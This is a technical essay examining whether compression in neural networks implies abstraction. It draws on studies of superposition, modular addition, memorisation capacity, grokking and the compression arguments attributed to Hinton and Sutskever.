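Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Five equally active features in two neurons give F = 5 and a ratio of 2.5. If one feature accounts for 60% of the activity and the other four for 10% each, F falls to 3.4 and the ratio to 1.7. Bereska and colleagues call a ratio of 1 the lossless limit, because above it the features have to interfere with each other.

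In toy models, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. In larger networks, it depends on how well the sparse autoencoder finds the features. Bereska and colleagues also applied it during grokking, when a network that has fitted its training data suddenly begins to answer new cases correctly. Superposition dropped sharply at that point, so in this case at least, finding a general solution went along with less of it.

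"Lossy" and "lossless" here refer to the values of features inside the network, not to whether someone can recover a text. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together can produce the same activations as feature 2 alone at a lower value, and later layers that receive only those activations can't distinguish the two cases. The ratio of 2.5 is the number of features per neuron, not the number of bits in the weights or in any file.

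Arithmetic coding can use a network with a lot of interference and still reproduce a text exactly, because the receiver's copy of the network has the same interference. If interference lowers the probability the network assigns to the correct next word from 1/2 to 1/4, the file gets one bit longer, but the receiver still decodes the right word.

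## Telling packed storage from a shared rule

A network can save space by overlapping the items it stores or by learning a rule that connects them. Addition modulo 113 makes the two easy to compare, because the full list of answers is short and researchers know in detail how some trained networks compute them. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is above 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

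There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so storing it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, and a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits.

### Three networks for one table

The simplest network has a separate hidden unit for every sum. The unit for 100 + 50 receives a 1 when the first number is 100 and another 1 when the second is 50. It subtracts 1 from the total and applies ReLU, so it is active only when both numbers match, and it then activates the output for 37. Each unit has 226 incoming weights, one for each possible value of either number, and 113 outgoing ones. That makes:

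12,769 × (226 + 113) ≈ 4.3 million weights

All but three of each unit's weights are zero, so most of them do nothing.

A packed network uses every weight. Morris and colleagues estimated that their networks could store 3.6 bits per parameter. At that capacity, the table fits in about 24,000 parameters, roughly 180 times fewer, which looks like impressive compression.

But suppose someone replaces every answer with a random number from 0 to 112. The new table also contains about 87,000 bits, so it also needs about 24,000 parameters. The saving therefore comes entirely from storing data in weights that the simplest network left at zero, not from the rules of arithmetic.

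A network that uses a rule can be far smaller. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that two hidden units are enough if they apply the sine function instead of ReLU. One way to set the weights is to arrange the 113 numbers around a circle:

1. Turn each number a into the angle 2πa/113.
2. Add the two angles. Going past 113 means completing a full turn, so 150 ends up at the same point on the circle as 37.
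3. Use one hidden unit to calculate the sine of the total angle and the other to calculate its cosine. A cosine is a sine shifted by a quarter turn, so the second unit adds an extra eighth of a turn for each of the two numbers.
4. Compare the result with the sine and cosine of each possible answer c. This gives c a score of cos(2π(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

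The network applies the same incoming weights to both numbers, so it has 2 × 113 incoming and 2 × 113 outgoing weights, or 452 in total. At 16 bits each, they take up about 7,200 bits, a twelfth the size of the table.

| Number of weights | One unit per sum | Packed | Sine network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 4.3 million | 24,000 | 452 |
| Random answers to the same sums | 4.3 million | 24,000 | Too small |
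| Addition modulo 1,130 | 4.3 billion | 3.6 million | 4,520 |

These figures are illustrative calculations, and real networks this small might not reach 3.6 bits per parameter. The sine network for 1,130 would also need more precise weights, because neighbouring answers lie closer together on the circle.

Dense storage can save parameters without producing abstraction because it only packs more bits into each parameter. The parameters together must still store 87,000 bits. A rule reduces that total. By the counting argument, a network can store this table in far fewer bits only by using some regularity in it.

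That regularity could be much simpler than addition. The order of the two numbers doesn't affect the answer, so a list needs only 6,441 answers, which take about 44,000 bits. A network could halve its storage using this fact alone and still be unable to work out a sum it hadn't stored in either order.

The length of a rule also depends on the operations available to the network. Huang and Li show that a sine network with two hidden units and adjustable offsets can add any number of inputs. A ReLU network without offsets needs a width that grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

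### What a trained network does

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 30% of the sums modulo 113. It learned to answer almost all of the remaining 8,900 or so correctly.

Based on its reported dimensions, the network had roughly 227,000 parameters, about nine times as many as the packed network would need. It had ample room to store the whole table but still learned a rule, so a shortage of parameters can't have forced it to generalise.

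The network used the same circle at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, each number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. Using several frequencies makes the correct answer easier to distinguish. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number up would score 0.998. With all five frequencies counted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

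*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this network's development as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The network meets this reference's definition of abstraction, as shown by its performance on unseen sums and the circle in its weights. Its size provides no further evidence of abstraction.

### Facts stored as a sum

Researchers have also designed networks to pack unrelated items. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) build a layer that stores facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". Each fact has a key (France) and a value (Paris), and both are directions in the network's activations.

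The simplest version of the idea is an old one called a Hebbian memory. It makes a small table of weights for each fact, which turns that fact's key into its value, and adds all the tables together:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Here k₁ and v₁ are the key and value of the first fact. Looking up k₁ gives:

W k₁ = v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁) + v₃(k₃ · k₁) + …

If every key has length one, the first term is exactly the right value. The other terms are interference, which Garcia and colleagues call cross-talk. If the keys for France and Japan overlap by 0.1, looking up France returns Paris plus a tenth of Tokyo, which is still much closer to Paris. But with enough facts, the small errors can add up until the result is closer to some other city.

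Garcia and colleagues reduce the cross-talk by passing each key through two tables of random weights and multiplying the results together. This approximately squares the overlaps, so 0.1 becomes 0.01. When the keys and values point evenly in all directions, the correct value beats every wrong one by at least:

1 − C√(F log F / (m d))

F is the number of facts, m the number of hidden units, d the number of dimensions in a key, and C a constant. The number of weights is proportional to m × d, so it must grow in proportion to F log F to keep this margin above zero. Doubling the number of facts from 12,769 would require slightly more than twice as many weights.

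They prove that no other design with a fixed number of bits per parameter can have a better growth rate, because the layer must be able to store any set of facts. If each sum modulo 113 had its own unrelated key, the layer would store the real answers and random ones in the same way, with one term per sum. It would have no term for a sum its designer left out.

In their tests, an earlier design needed between 10 and 104 times as many parameters as their best design to store the same number of facts. This saving did not come from finding a new connection between the facts, so even a hundredfold reduction in parameters need not involve abstraction. Layers that they trained in the ordinary way were about 6 to 10 times smaller than their best design.

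Separate storage also lets you change some facts without affecting others. Garcia and colleagues put a layer of this kind into a small transformer that answered questions about books and their authors. They then swapped in a new layer with 10% of the facts changed, and the transformer scored 0.999 out of 1 on a test of whether the changed facts had been updated and the others were intact. In the sine network, by contrast, changing the angle for 100 affects all 225 sums that contain 100.

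### Many small networks inside a large one

*Circuits in Superposition* packs whole calculations instead of facts. Its design takes many small networks that do unrelated jobs and puts them all into one large network:

1. Give each small network its own random set of directions in the large network's activations.
2. Represent each of its neurons by several neurons in the large network, which other small networks also use.
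3. Average over those copies to recover the original neuron's value. If only a few of the small networks are active at once, most of the copies will be free of interference.

The small networks share neurons, but none of them uses anything the others have learned. An image classifier and a chess program could share neurons this way even if their computations had nothing else in common.

*Circuits in Superposition 2*, which corrected the design's mathematics, gives a limit on the number of small networks. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is:

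D² / (z² d²)

Suppose the large network's width, D, is 10,000 neurons, each small network's width, d, is 10, and the number of small networks active at once, z, is two. If each small network had its own neurons, only 1,000 would fit, while the formula allows 250,000. But the large network has 100 million weights per layer, four times as many as the 250,000 small networks combined (25 million), so the design saves many neurons but no weights.

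In practice the saving in neurons may be much smaller. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the design on a network with hand-set weights. According to a comment on that post, the design works when the small networks' weights total less than 0.4% of the large network's. In the example, that would allow 4,000 small networks. *Circuits in Superposition 2* adds that the largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards, when interference from earlier layers feeds into new calculations, so one-layer experiments can make packing look easier than it is.

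*Circuits in Superposition* also points out that the large network's shortest description must be at least as long as the descriptions of all the small networks added together. This holds only if the small networks are unrelated. A thousand networks that each add with a different modulus could be described together very briefly, with the circle rule and a list of the moduli, but packing them side by side would not produce that description.

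The general idea predates the current work on superposition. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many trained networks in a single set of weights and retrieved them individually. They called their method a complement to compression because it uses spare room in a network instead of shrinking the network.

### Leaving cases out of training

A stored table can't supply an answer it doesn't contain, so the most direct test for a rule is to leave some sums out of training and test the network on them. Nanda and colleagues' network got nearly all of these sums right, while guessing would get less than 1% right.

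A lower score would be harder to interpret. Suppose a network has stored its training sums and can also answer them in reverse order, so that after training on 100 + 50 it can answer 50 + 100. If the training set is a random 30% of the table, about 30% of the unseen sums appear there in reverse order, so this network would score around 30% on the unseen sums without being able to add. A careful tester would keep both orders of each test sum out of the training set.

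It also matters how different the unseen cases are from the training cases. Huang and Li trained networks to add sequences of numbers. Their sine networks stayed almost perfect on sequences much longer than those in training, but their ReLU networks did no better than guessing.

The test can also miss a rule. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on half of the sums modulo 113, after making up to 80% of the training answers wrong. With that many errors, the ReLU networks seemed not to have learned addition. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights, the networks answered new sums almost perfectly. The rule was already in the weights, but the stored wrong answers had obscured it.

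A perfect score also doesn't show that a network contains only a rule. In *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023), some networks reproduced the wrong answers in their training data and still got nearly every new sum right. They contained both a rule for addition and memorised exceptions.

### Shuffling the answers

A tester can also train the same kind of network on the same sums with the answers shuffled. Shuffling keeps each answer as common as before but removes its connection to the question. If the network needs as many parameters to learn the real answers as the shuffled ones, it is probably packing both sets into storage.

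The comparison has to be between the number of parameters each network needs, because both may score 100% on their training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 227,000 parameters could hold about 800,000 bits, which is enough for nine shuffled tables. Fitting one of them would show that the network has plenty of capacity, but not how the same design handles real addition, where Nanda and colleagues found that it uses a rule.

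A fairer comparison is between the smallest networks that can learn each table. Even this can miss a rule if the networks are poorly trained, as with Basareh and colleagues' less carefully tuned networks. The real table could also need a smaller network merely because the network uses the fact that order doesn't matter. The shuffled control shows that some regularity helped, but not which one.

### Watching the cost grow

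Another sign of packing is that the network needs more resources for every new item. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers trained on addition modulo 113. It measured resource use by the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

When the answers were random, networks trained on more sums needed a larger norm to answer with the same confidence. The norm needed by networks that used the circle rule did not depend on the number of training sums.

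This is the expected pattern, but a norm is not a number of bits. Doubling every weight doubles the norm without making the file longer. The results also varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and a few of the memorising networks had a smaller norm than the ones with a rule. To select the networks that used the rule, Varma and colleagues checked that more than 95% of the strength of the output came from the expected sines and cosines. They could do this only because they already knew which rule to look for.

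The choice of what to count can also mislead. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of frequencies a network uses changes with the modulus. In networks with several layers or a trainable embedding table, the number grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. In networks with one hidden layer and no such table, it was about half the modulus, or 56 for addition modulo 113. McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out versions of the same general procedure. Someone who saw only the steep growth in the simpler networks might wrongly conclude that they had no rule.

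Many real tasks also combine a rule with exceptions, as English does with regular and irregular past tenses. A network that learned both would need extra capacity for each irregular verb but almost none for each regular one, so the average capacity it used per verb would depend on how many irregular verbs the tester included.

### Intervening on the supposed rule

The strongest evidence comes from changing the part of the network thought to contain the rule. Nanda and colleagues found that their network computed its answers from ten directions in its last layer of hidden units, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. When they removed those directions, the average log loss rose from almost zero to about 7.6 bits per answer, worse than the 6.8 bits from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept those ten directions and removed everything else, the loss was half that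 of the original network.

The damage alone is weak evidence of a shared rule. Every weight in a packed network helps store many items, so removing a shared part can ruin many answers at once. The improvement after removing everything else is stronger evidence, because a packed network would have lost answers.

A stricter test would be to alter the rule and predict the new answers. If the network adds angles, increasing the total angle by 2πk/113 at each frequency k should raise every answer by 1, even for sums left out of training. One simple change seems unlikely to do the same to a table of separately stored answers.

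An intervention can fail to isolate a rule even when the network has learned one. Liu and Lu tried sorting whole neurons into those that generalise and those that memorise. Keeping only the first group improved accuracy on new sums, but less than their frequency filter did, because the rule was spread across neurons that also stored wrong answers. Doshi and colleagues used a different activation function and found that the neurons divided more cleanly. Removing those with the least regular weights erased memorised wrong answers and left accuracy on new sums high.

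All these experiments relied on knowing that the rule involved sines and cosines, but for most of what a language model does, nobody knows the rule in advance. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a more general method, which looks for a way to split a network's weights into components so that the ones needed for each input have the shortest possible description.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, intervened on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 language model. They used about 20 million tokens of text to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions were, on average, to changes in its weights along different directions. Average sensitivity is high for directions that matter for many inputs and low for those that matter for only a few.

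Removing the low-sensitivity directions made the model much worse at reciting passages from its training data, and also worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. It could still reason logically, and it could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the relevant text. This suggests that recitation and recall depend more than reasoning does on narrowly used parts of the network.

The result for arithmetic is harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialised directions, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sums. Their method separates widely used parts of the network from rarely used ones, which is not quite the same as separating rules from stored items. A general rule for addition could look specialised in their measurements because most text contains little arithmetic.

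### Abstract features can overlap too

A defender of the argument from compression could reply that superposed items need not be isolated facts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) give good reasons to take this reply seriously in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on the activations of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and sparsity of this kind makes superposition possible.

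One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoders on text alone. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. Some responded both to examples of a thing and to discussion of it, such as insecure code and abstract descriptions of security flaws. Strengthening or weakening a feature could also change the model's output in ways that matched the feature's apparent meaning.

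Features like these count as abstractions, and they can also save bits. A model with a separate feature for the bridge in each of ten languages might have to store the bridge's location ten times, while a model with a single feature could store it once and use it in every language. That saving comes from treating the ten cases as one, and it would remain even if the feature had a dimension to itself.

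Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their list of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's calculations. About 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Still, the examples show that overlapping storage need not be a collection of unrelated facts.

Finding superposition in a network therefore doesn't show whether it has learned an abstraction, or vice versa. Garcia and colleagues' layer overlaps arbitrary facts, while Claude's overlapping features include general concepts. Nanda and colleagues' network needed only ten directions among its 512 last-layer neurons for its rule, so it didn't have to overlap them. The network with one unit per sum has neither overlap nor a rule. Superposition did fall when Bereska and colleagues' network began to generalise, so superposition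 and abstraction can change together during training.

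## What experiments show when capacity runs short

People who argue that compression implies understanding often add that a network without room to store all its examples has to find out what those examples have in common. The researcher Henry Conklin, for example, writes in Princeton's essay on lossy compression that "a lossy format is forced to abstract."

Suppose a network can store 100,000 bits, and its training data is the list of 10,000 random telephone numbers, which contains about 232,500 bits. There are three things the network could do:

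1. **Omit some of the data.** It could store about 4,300 numbers in full and nothing about the others. Or it could store the first three digits of all 10,000, which also takes about 100,000 bits.
2. **Pack the data more densely.** If the network holds only 50,000 bits because it leaves many weights unused, it could overlap the numbers and fit more of them in. Once it holds 100,000 bits, further overlap only causes errors.
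3. **Share a rule.** Random telephone numbers have no rule to find. But if the data were a long list of sums, the network could replace most of the list with a procedure for addition.

A shortage of capacity therefore guarantees only that the network can't keep a separate copy of everything. To establish that the shortage forces networks to generalise, an experiment would have to show that networks learn rules because they lack capacity, and that similar networks with more capacity don't learn them.

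### Filling networks with random strings

The most direct evidence comes from Morris and colleagues, who measured how much their networks could store and then gave them more than that.

They began with random strings, so that there was no rule to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was a random choice from 2,048 possibilities. A token of this kind carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. They trained small networks of the GPT-2 type on different numbers of strings, N, and calculated how much each network had memorised:

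bits memorised = 704 × N − the network's log loss summed over all the strings

Each string would still take all 704 bits to encode using a network that had learned nothing, and no bits using one that had memorized the strings perfectly.

The memorised total rose with the number of strings and then levelled off. One network with 667,000 parameters memorised about 2.6 million bits, enough for about 3,700 complete strings. Morris and colleagues defined a network's capacity as the highest total it memorised at any dataset size. With 16-bit weights, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, and individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. With 32-bit weights, the average was 3.83, so doubling the size of the file increased capacity by only 9%. The true capacities may be higher, because training doesn't always find the best weights.

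Beyond that limit, the networks lost information. In one test, a network was given about three times as much random data as it could hold, and the compression rates of the strings formed a single bell curve. The network seems to have kept a little of every string instead of some strings whole.

### The same experiment with real text

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, after removing duplicates. With real text, a low log loss can come from memorisation or generalisation.

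To separate memorisation from generalisation, the researchers compared each network with a reference model that had trained on much more text. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model's predictions and 150 with the network's, the 50-bit difference counts as memorised. Any saving that the reference model also achieves counts as generalisation.

As the training text grew, the total the network memorised rose until the network was roughly full, then fell. The loss on unseen text rose as the training set approached the network's capacity, then dropped rapidly once the training set exceeded it. This pattern, in which performance gets worse before it gets better, is called double descent. The turning point came at around 100,000 passages, depending on the size of the network.

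Another test measured whether the networks could complete a passage from its first 32 tokens. Networks trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage. Those trained on large datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their remaining successes seem to have come from general knowledge of text.

But the networks still memorised some passages. Morris and colleagues examined what a network of 20 million parameters had memorised most after training on more English text than it could hold. The most memorised passages tended to be those with the rarest words, and 17 of the top 20 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The network could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. A network short of capacity can apparently use general patterns for ordinary text and still use some of its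 capacity to memorise unusual passages.

### Does the shortage cause the generalisation?

Morris and colleagues suggest, as "one theory" of the turning point, that once a network can't memorise examples individually, it has to share information between them to save capacity, and that this sharing leads to generalisation.

The turning point came roughly where the measured capacity predicted, which is consistent with a shortage of capacity causing it, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Adding text uses up capacity, and it also gives the network more examples of each word and grammatical pattern. Those extra examples would make general patterns easier to learn however much capacity the network had.

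The random strings are another reason for caution, because Morris and colleagues report double descent there too, again at the point where the data exceeded capacity. The best possible prediction for a new random string gives all 2,048 tokens equal probability, for a loss of 11 bits per token. A network that has memorised its training strings does worse because it gives high probability to tokens that turn out to be wrong. Random strings have no rule to find, so its later improvement can only come from spreading probability more evenly. Part of the improvement on real text might have the same source, although this can't explain why the networks ended up predicting new text well.

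Large language models are trained on far more data than they can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, which is far too little to store most of the text word for word.

### Storing examples or storing features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues had already found a similar switch in networks small enough to inspect directly, in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). They used the same kind of toy model that had arranged five features in a pentagon, but with 10,000 features, about ten of which were active in each example. The network had to compress each example into two dimensions and then reconstruct it.

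With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction, so six examples would form a hexagon. The directions of the features had no such regular pattern. With many examples, the network arranged five of the features in a pentagon and barely represented the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, the error on new examples rose and then fell, another case of double descent.

The networks used superposition in both regimes, overlapping individual examples when they were memorising and general features when they were generalising. The networks that generalised learned features that applied to new examples, but only 5 out of 10,000.

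Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the results in a comment published with the paper, tested two explanations for the switch. The first was that the weights could no longer grow large enough to keep all the examples apart. If so, changing the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, should have moved the switch, but it didn't. The second was that the network needed to see each feature several times, in different combinations, before it could tell the features apart. This explanation fitted better because, at several levels of sparsity, the switch came when each feature had appeared in about ten examples. If a feature is active in one example out of a thousand, that takes about 10,000 examples. The match was less close in networks with more dimensions.

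An informal follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) makes a shortage of capacity look even less likely to be the cause. After trying a range of learning rates, the researchers found that memorising gave the lowest training loss for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples. In the original experiments, networks had learned general features on datasets of about 10,000 examples or more. Between those two sizes, they generalised even though memorising would have fitted their training data better.

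The follow-up also found that with more than about 1,000 examples, the best memorising networks began to store clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. This falls between memorising and generalising, because a cluster captures something its members have in common but loses the differences between them.

### Grokking with room to spare

Grokking is a useful test of the claim because a single network goes from memorising to generalising, often after a long delay, without changing size. (Morris and colleagues also use the word "grokking" for the switch in their experiments, but they compared separate networks with different amounts of data.)

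These networks aren't short of parameters either. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 113. For addition, they used 20% of the table, about 2,550 answers or 17,400 bits. Those answers would have filled only about 2% of their network's capacity. The network had the same dimensions as the one Nanda and colleagues studied.

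Varma and colleagues propose that the pressure to generalise comes from weight decay. With weight decay, training minimises a total with two parts:

total = log loss + (α / 2) × (the sum of the squared weights)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger weights make the network's answers more confident, which lowers the log loss when the answers are right but raises the penalty. Grokking would then happen like this:

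1. The network quickly learns to memorise its training answers.
2. A general rule develops more slowly in the same weights.
3. The rule can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. Training therefore lowers the total by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorised answers.

Memorising needs larger weights as the number of sums grows, but using the rule does not, so with few enough training examples memorising should need smaller weights than the rule. Varma and colleagues tested this by training a network on the whole addition table, so that it learned the rule, and then continuing its training on a small part of the table. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero, which they call "ungrokking". The size at which this happened was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as they had predicted.

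They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up able to answer only some new sums. In one example, accuracy on new sums settled at 83%.

Ungrokking is good evidence that economy in the size of the weights, not their number, can decide whether a network keeps a rule. The network had already learned to add, and it lost the ability when it could memorise the examples with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly. They suspect that other aspects of training can have an effect similar to weight decay.

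### Measuring the description as it shrinks

DeMoss and colleagues measured something closer to the model description length. At many points during training, they did the following:

1. Simplify the network's tables of weights and round the numbers.
2. Check that the loss on the training data has changed by less than a fixed tolerance.
3. Compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary compression program.
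4. Try other amounts of simplification and rounding, and keep the smallest file that passes the check.

Without the first two steps, the file stayed almost the same size throughout training, because most of it was random noise left over from the starting weights and the training process. Adding those steps made the files 30 to 40 times smaller. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the file then grew while the network memorised its training answers and shrank as it began to solve new problems. Without weight decay or any other regularisation (methods that discourage complicated solutions), the file usually stayed large and the network never generalised.

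In a plain-language summary of the work, DeMoss and colleagues point out that the parameter count can't be the right measure of complexity here, because it is the same before and after training. For the same reason, a change in the number of parameters can't explain why a network switches from memorising to using a rule. But the number of bits that each weight can usefully hold may change. DeMoss and colleagues give a simplified formula for it:

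bits per weight = log₂(λ / δ)

Here λ is the largest value the weight can take, and δ is the smallest difference in its value that matters. If λ is 1 and δ is 0.01, the weight can hold about 6.6 bits. Weight decay limits λ. DeMoss and colleagues also added random noise to the weights during training, which raises δ because the network can't rely on differences smaller than the noise. Halving λ or doubling δ removes one bit from every weight without changing the number of weights.

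A defender of the claim could therefore say that regularisation creates a shortage of bits. This version is better than one about a shortage of parameters, but limiting the size of the weights didn't guarantee a short description of the network. DeMoss and colleagues found that networks with ordinary weight decay could still store a lot of fine detail, and that adding a penalty on complicated weight matrices produced shorter descriptions.

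Their compressed file sizes are only upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, so a better method might find much shorter ones. When they used rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall didn't show up for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. None of the descriptions was short enough for the theorem they used to guarantee anything about accuracy on new sums.

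### Learning rules and exceptions together

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) build a mathematical model of data that mix a rule with exceptions, as English past tenses do.

In their model, each example x is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a hidden rule:

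label = the sign of (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the same for every example. A fraction ε of the examples have random labels instead, which represent isolated facts. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. Farné and colleagues then test whether the learner correctly labels new examples that follow the rule and whether it can recall the random labels from training.

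The simplest learner is a linear classifier with one weight for each number in an example, which is just enough to express the rule. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get about half the facts wrong, because their labels are random and agree with the rule only half the time. Fitting the facts moves the weights away from the values that express the rule. When 10% of the labels were random and there were about 2.2 examples for each weight, no amount of regularisation made the classifier good at both recalling the facts and applying the rule. With one choice of loss, it could recall every fact, but it then applied the rule less accurately.

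A learner with more capacity can avoid much of this conflict. Farné and colleagues analysed methods equivalent to an infinitely wide network whose first layer has fixed random weights. A version based on ReLU could recall almost all the facts and still apply the rule well. With so few examples, even the best possible method would get 20.1% of new cases wrong. The ReLU version's error rate fell to 20.3% when they tuned the regularisation only for applying the rule.

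Having enough capacity wasn't sufficient either, because a version with a different activation function was just as wide but couldn't both learn the rule and memorize the facts well. The result depended on how each version divided its capacity between a part that lined up with the rule and a part that could absorb the facts. In a further test based on the CIFAR-10 photographs, deeper networks that learned their own features also reduced the conflict. In this model, then, a shortage of capacity forces a trade-off between learning the rule and memorizing the facts.

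Liu and Lu found a related pattern when they trained networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden units on sums, some of which had wrong answers. Networks too small to fit all the wrong answers often gave the correct answer even to sums that had a wrong one in the training data. This supports the claim about shortage, since these networks kept the rule and left out the exceptions.

But as the networks approached the size at which they could just fit all their training answers, they got worse at new sums. Beyond that size they improved again, and larger networks did at least as well as smaller ones. Accuracy levelled off with some activation functions but kept rising over more of the range of sizes with ReLU. Stronger weight decay moved the turning point to larger networks, presumably because it reduced how much each network could store.

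Adding capacity therefore helped these networks generalise once they had enough to store the exceptions as well as the rule. Networks with barely enough capacity for both generalised worst. Liu and Lu also found that networks learned the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones at the very start of training, so they weren't just storing the exceptions in capacity left over from the rule.

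### Training as lossy compression

Conklin's essay accompanies a study of much larger models, *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The study compares 75 language models with publicly available weights and follows several others through training.

The study doesn't measure the parameter count, the model description length or the data code length. It measures how much information a model's activations carry about the text, using a quantity called mutual information. The mutual information between two things, written I, is the amount that knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. If X is the input text, Y the text that follows and Z the model's activations, the study uses three measures:

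complexity = I(X; Z)

expressivity = I(Y; Z)

optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

An ideal lossy compression, in this sense, has an optimality of 1 and keeps only the information about the input that helps predict the text that follows.

To estimate these quantities, Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through each model and compared the directions of its activations with 100 random directions. They considered at most four tokens of context at a time because most longer sequences occur too rarely for reliable estimates. The results are useful for comparing models on the same text, but they aren't exact measurements of everything the activations contain.

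OLMo2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, went through two phases in training. Its activations first gained information about the text that followed. Then, for most of the remaining training, they slowly lost information about the current token while keeping what helped predict the next one. At the end of training, all 75 models were fairly close to the ideal line.

Conklin and colleagues also compared measurements of 47 models with the models' scores on six benchmarks. Optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score, so models that discarded more irrelevant information tended to do better. Expressivity alone had almost no correlation with the average score (0.08). Optimality also had almost no correlation with scores on a test of following precise instructions (0.07).

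These results give some support to the word "abstract" in Conklin's phrase. If a model gives two words similar activations because similar text follows them, it has grouped them by something useful, and the grouping may work in new sentences. But high optimality doesn't require much abstraction. Activations that recorded only one bit about the current word would score 1 if that bit were entirely relevant to the next word, and a much richer representation could get the same score.

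There is less support for the claim that abstraction is "forced". Conklin argues that a model has to forget because its weights are far smaller than its training data. The counting argument confirms that the model can't keep everything, but not that what it keeps will be abstract. For example, a list of the first three digits of every telephone number is lossy and groups together numbers that begin alike, but it gives no information about the dropped digits or about any number that isn't on the list.

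The comparison between model sizes also counts against the idea that a shortage of parameters forces models to abstract. If it did, the smallest model should have compressed the most. The OLMo2 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters both moved towards the ideal line during training, but the 1-billion-parameter model gained information in the first phase and then drifted slowly away from the line. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of parameters before it can compress complex data well.

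The pattern differs between model families. In Pythia, a model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed better than one with 6.9 billion. Both had trained on less than a tenth as much text as the smallest OLMo2 model, and Conklin and colleagues think the larger one hadn't trained for long enough. They also cite earlier studies of smaller networks, which found that the compression phase can depend on the activation function and that networks can generalise without that phase.

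## Where well-known arguments change the meaning of compression

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped establish neural networks, has argued that language models find deep analogies because they have too few parameters to store everything separately. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's and a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that they find hidden structure because they have to predict well. Both call this compression, but Hinton's argument implies that a larger model should rely less on analogies because it can store more separately, while Sutskever's implies that it should find more hidden structure.

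### Hinton's compost heap

In a podcast interview from June 2025, which The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025) transcribes, Hinton recalled asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4 couldn't search the web at the time. It replied that the two differ hugely in their scales of time and energy, but that a compost heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster as it produces more of them. Both are chain reactions. Hinton believes that GPT-4 had already understood this during training, for the following reasons:

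1. GPT-4 has about a trillion connections (parameters), while a human brain has about 100 trillion.
2. It needs to hold thousands of times more knowledge than a person.
3. To fit so much knowledge into so few connections, it has to compress the knowledge.
4. To compress knowledge, it has to see analogies. It can then store the idea of a chain reaction once, along with the ways in which each example differs.
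5. So it saw the analogy between the compost heap and the bomb.

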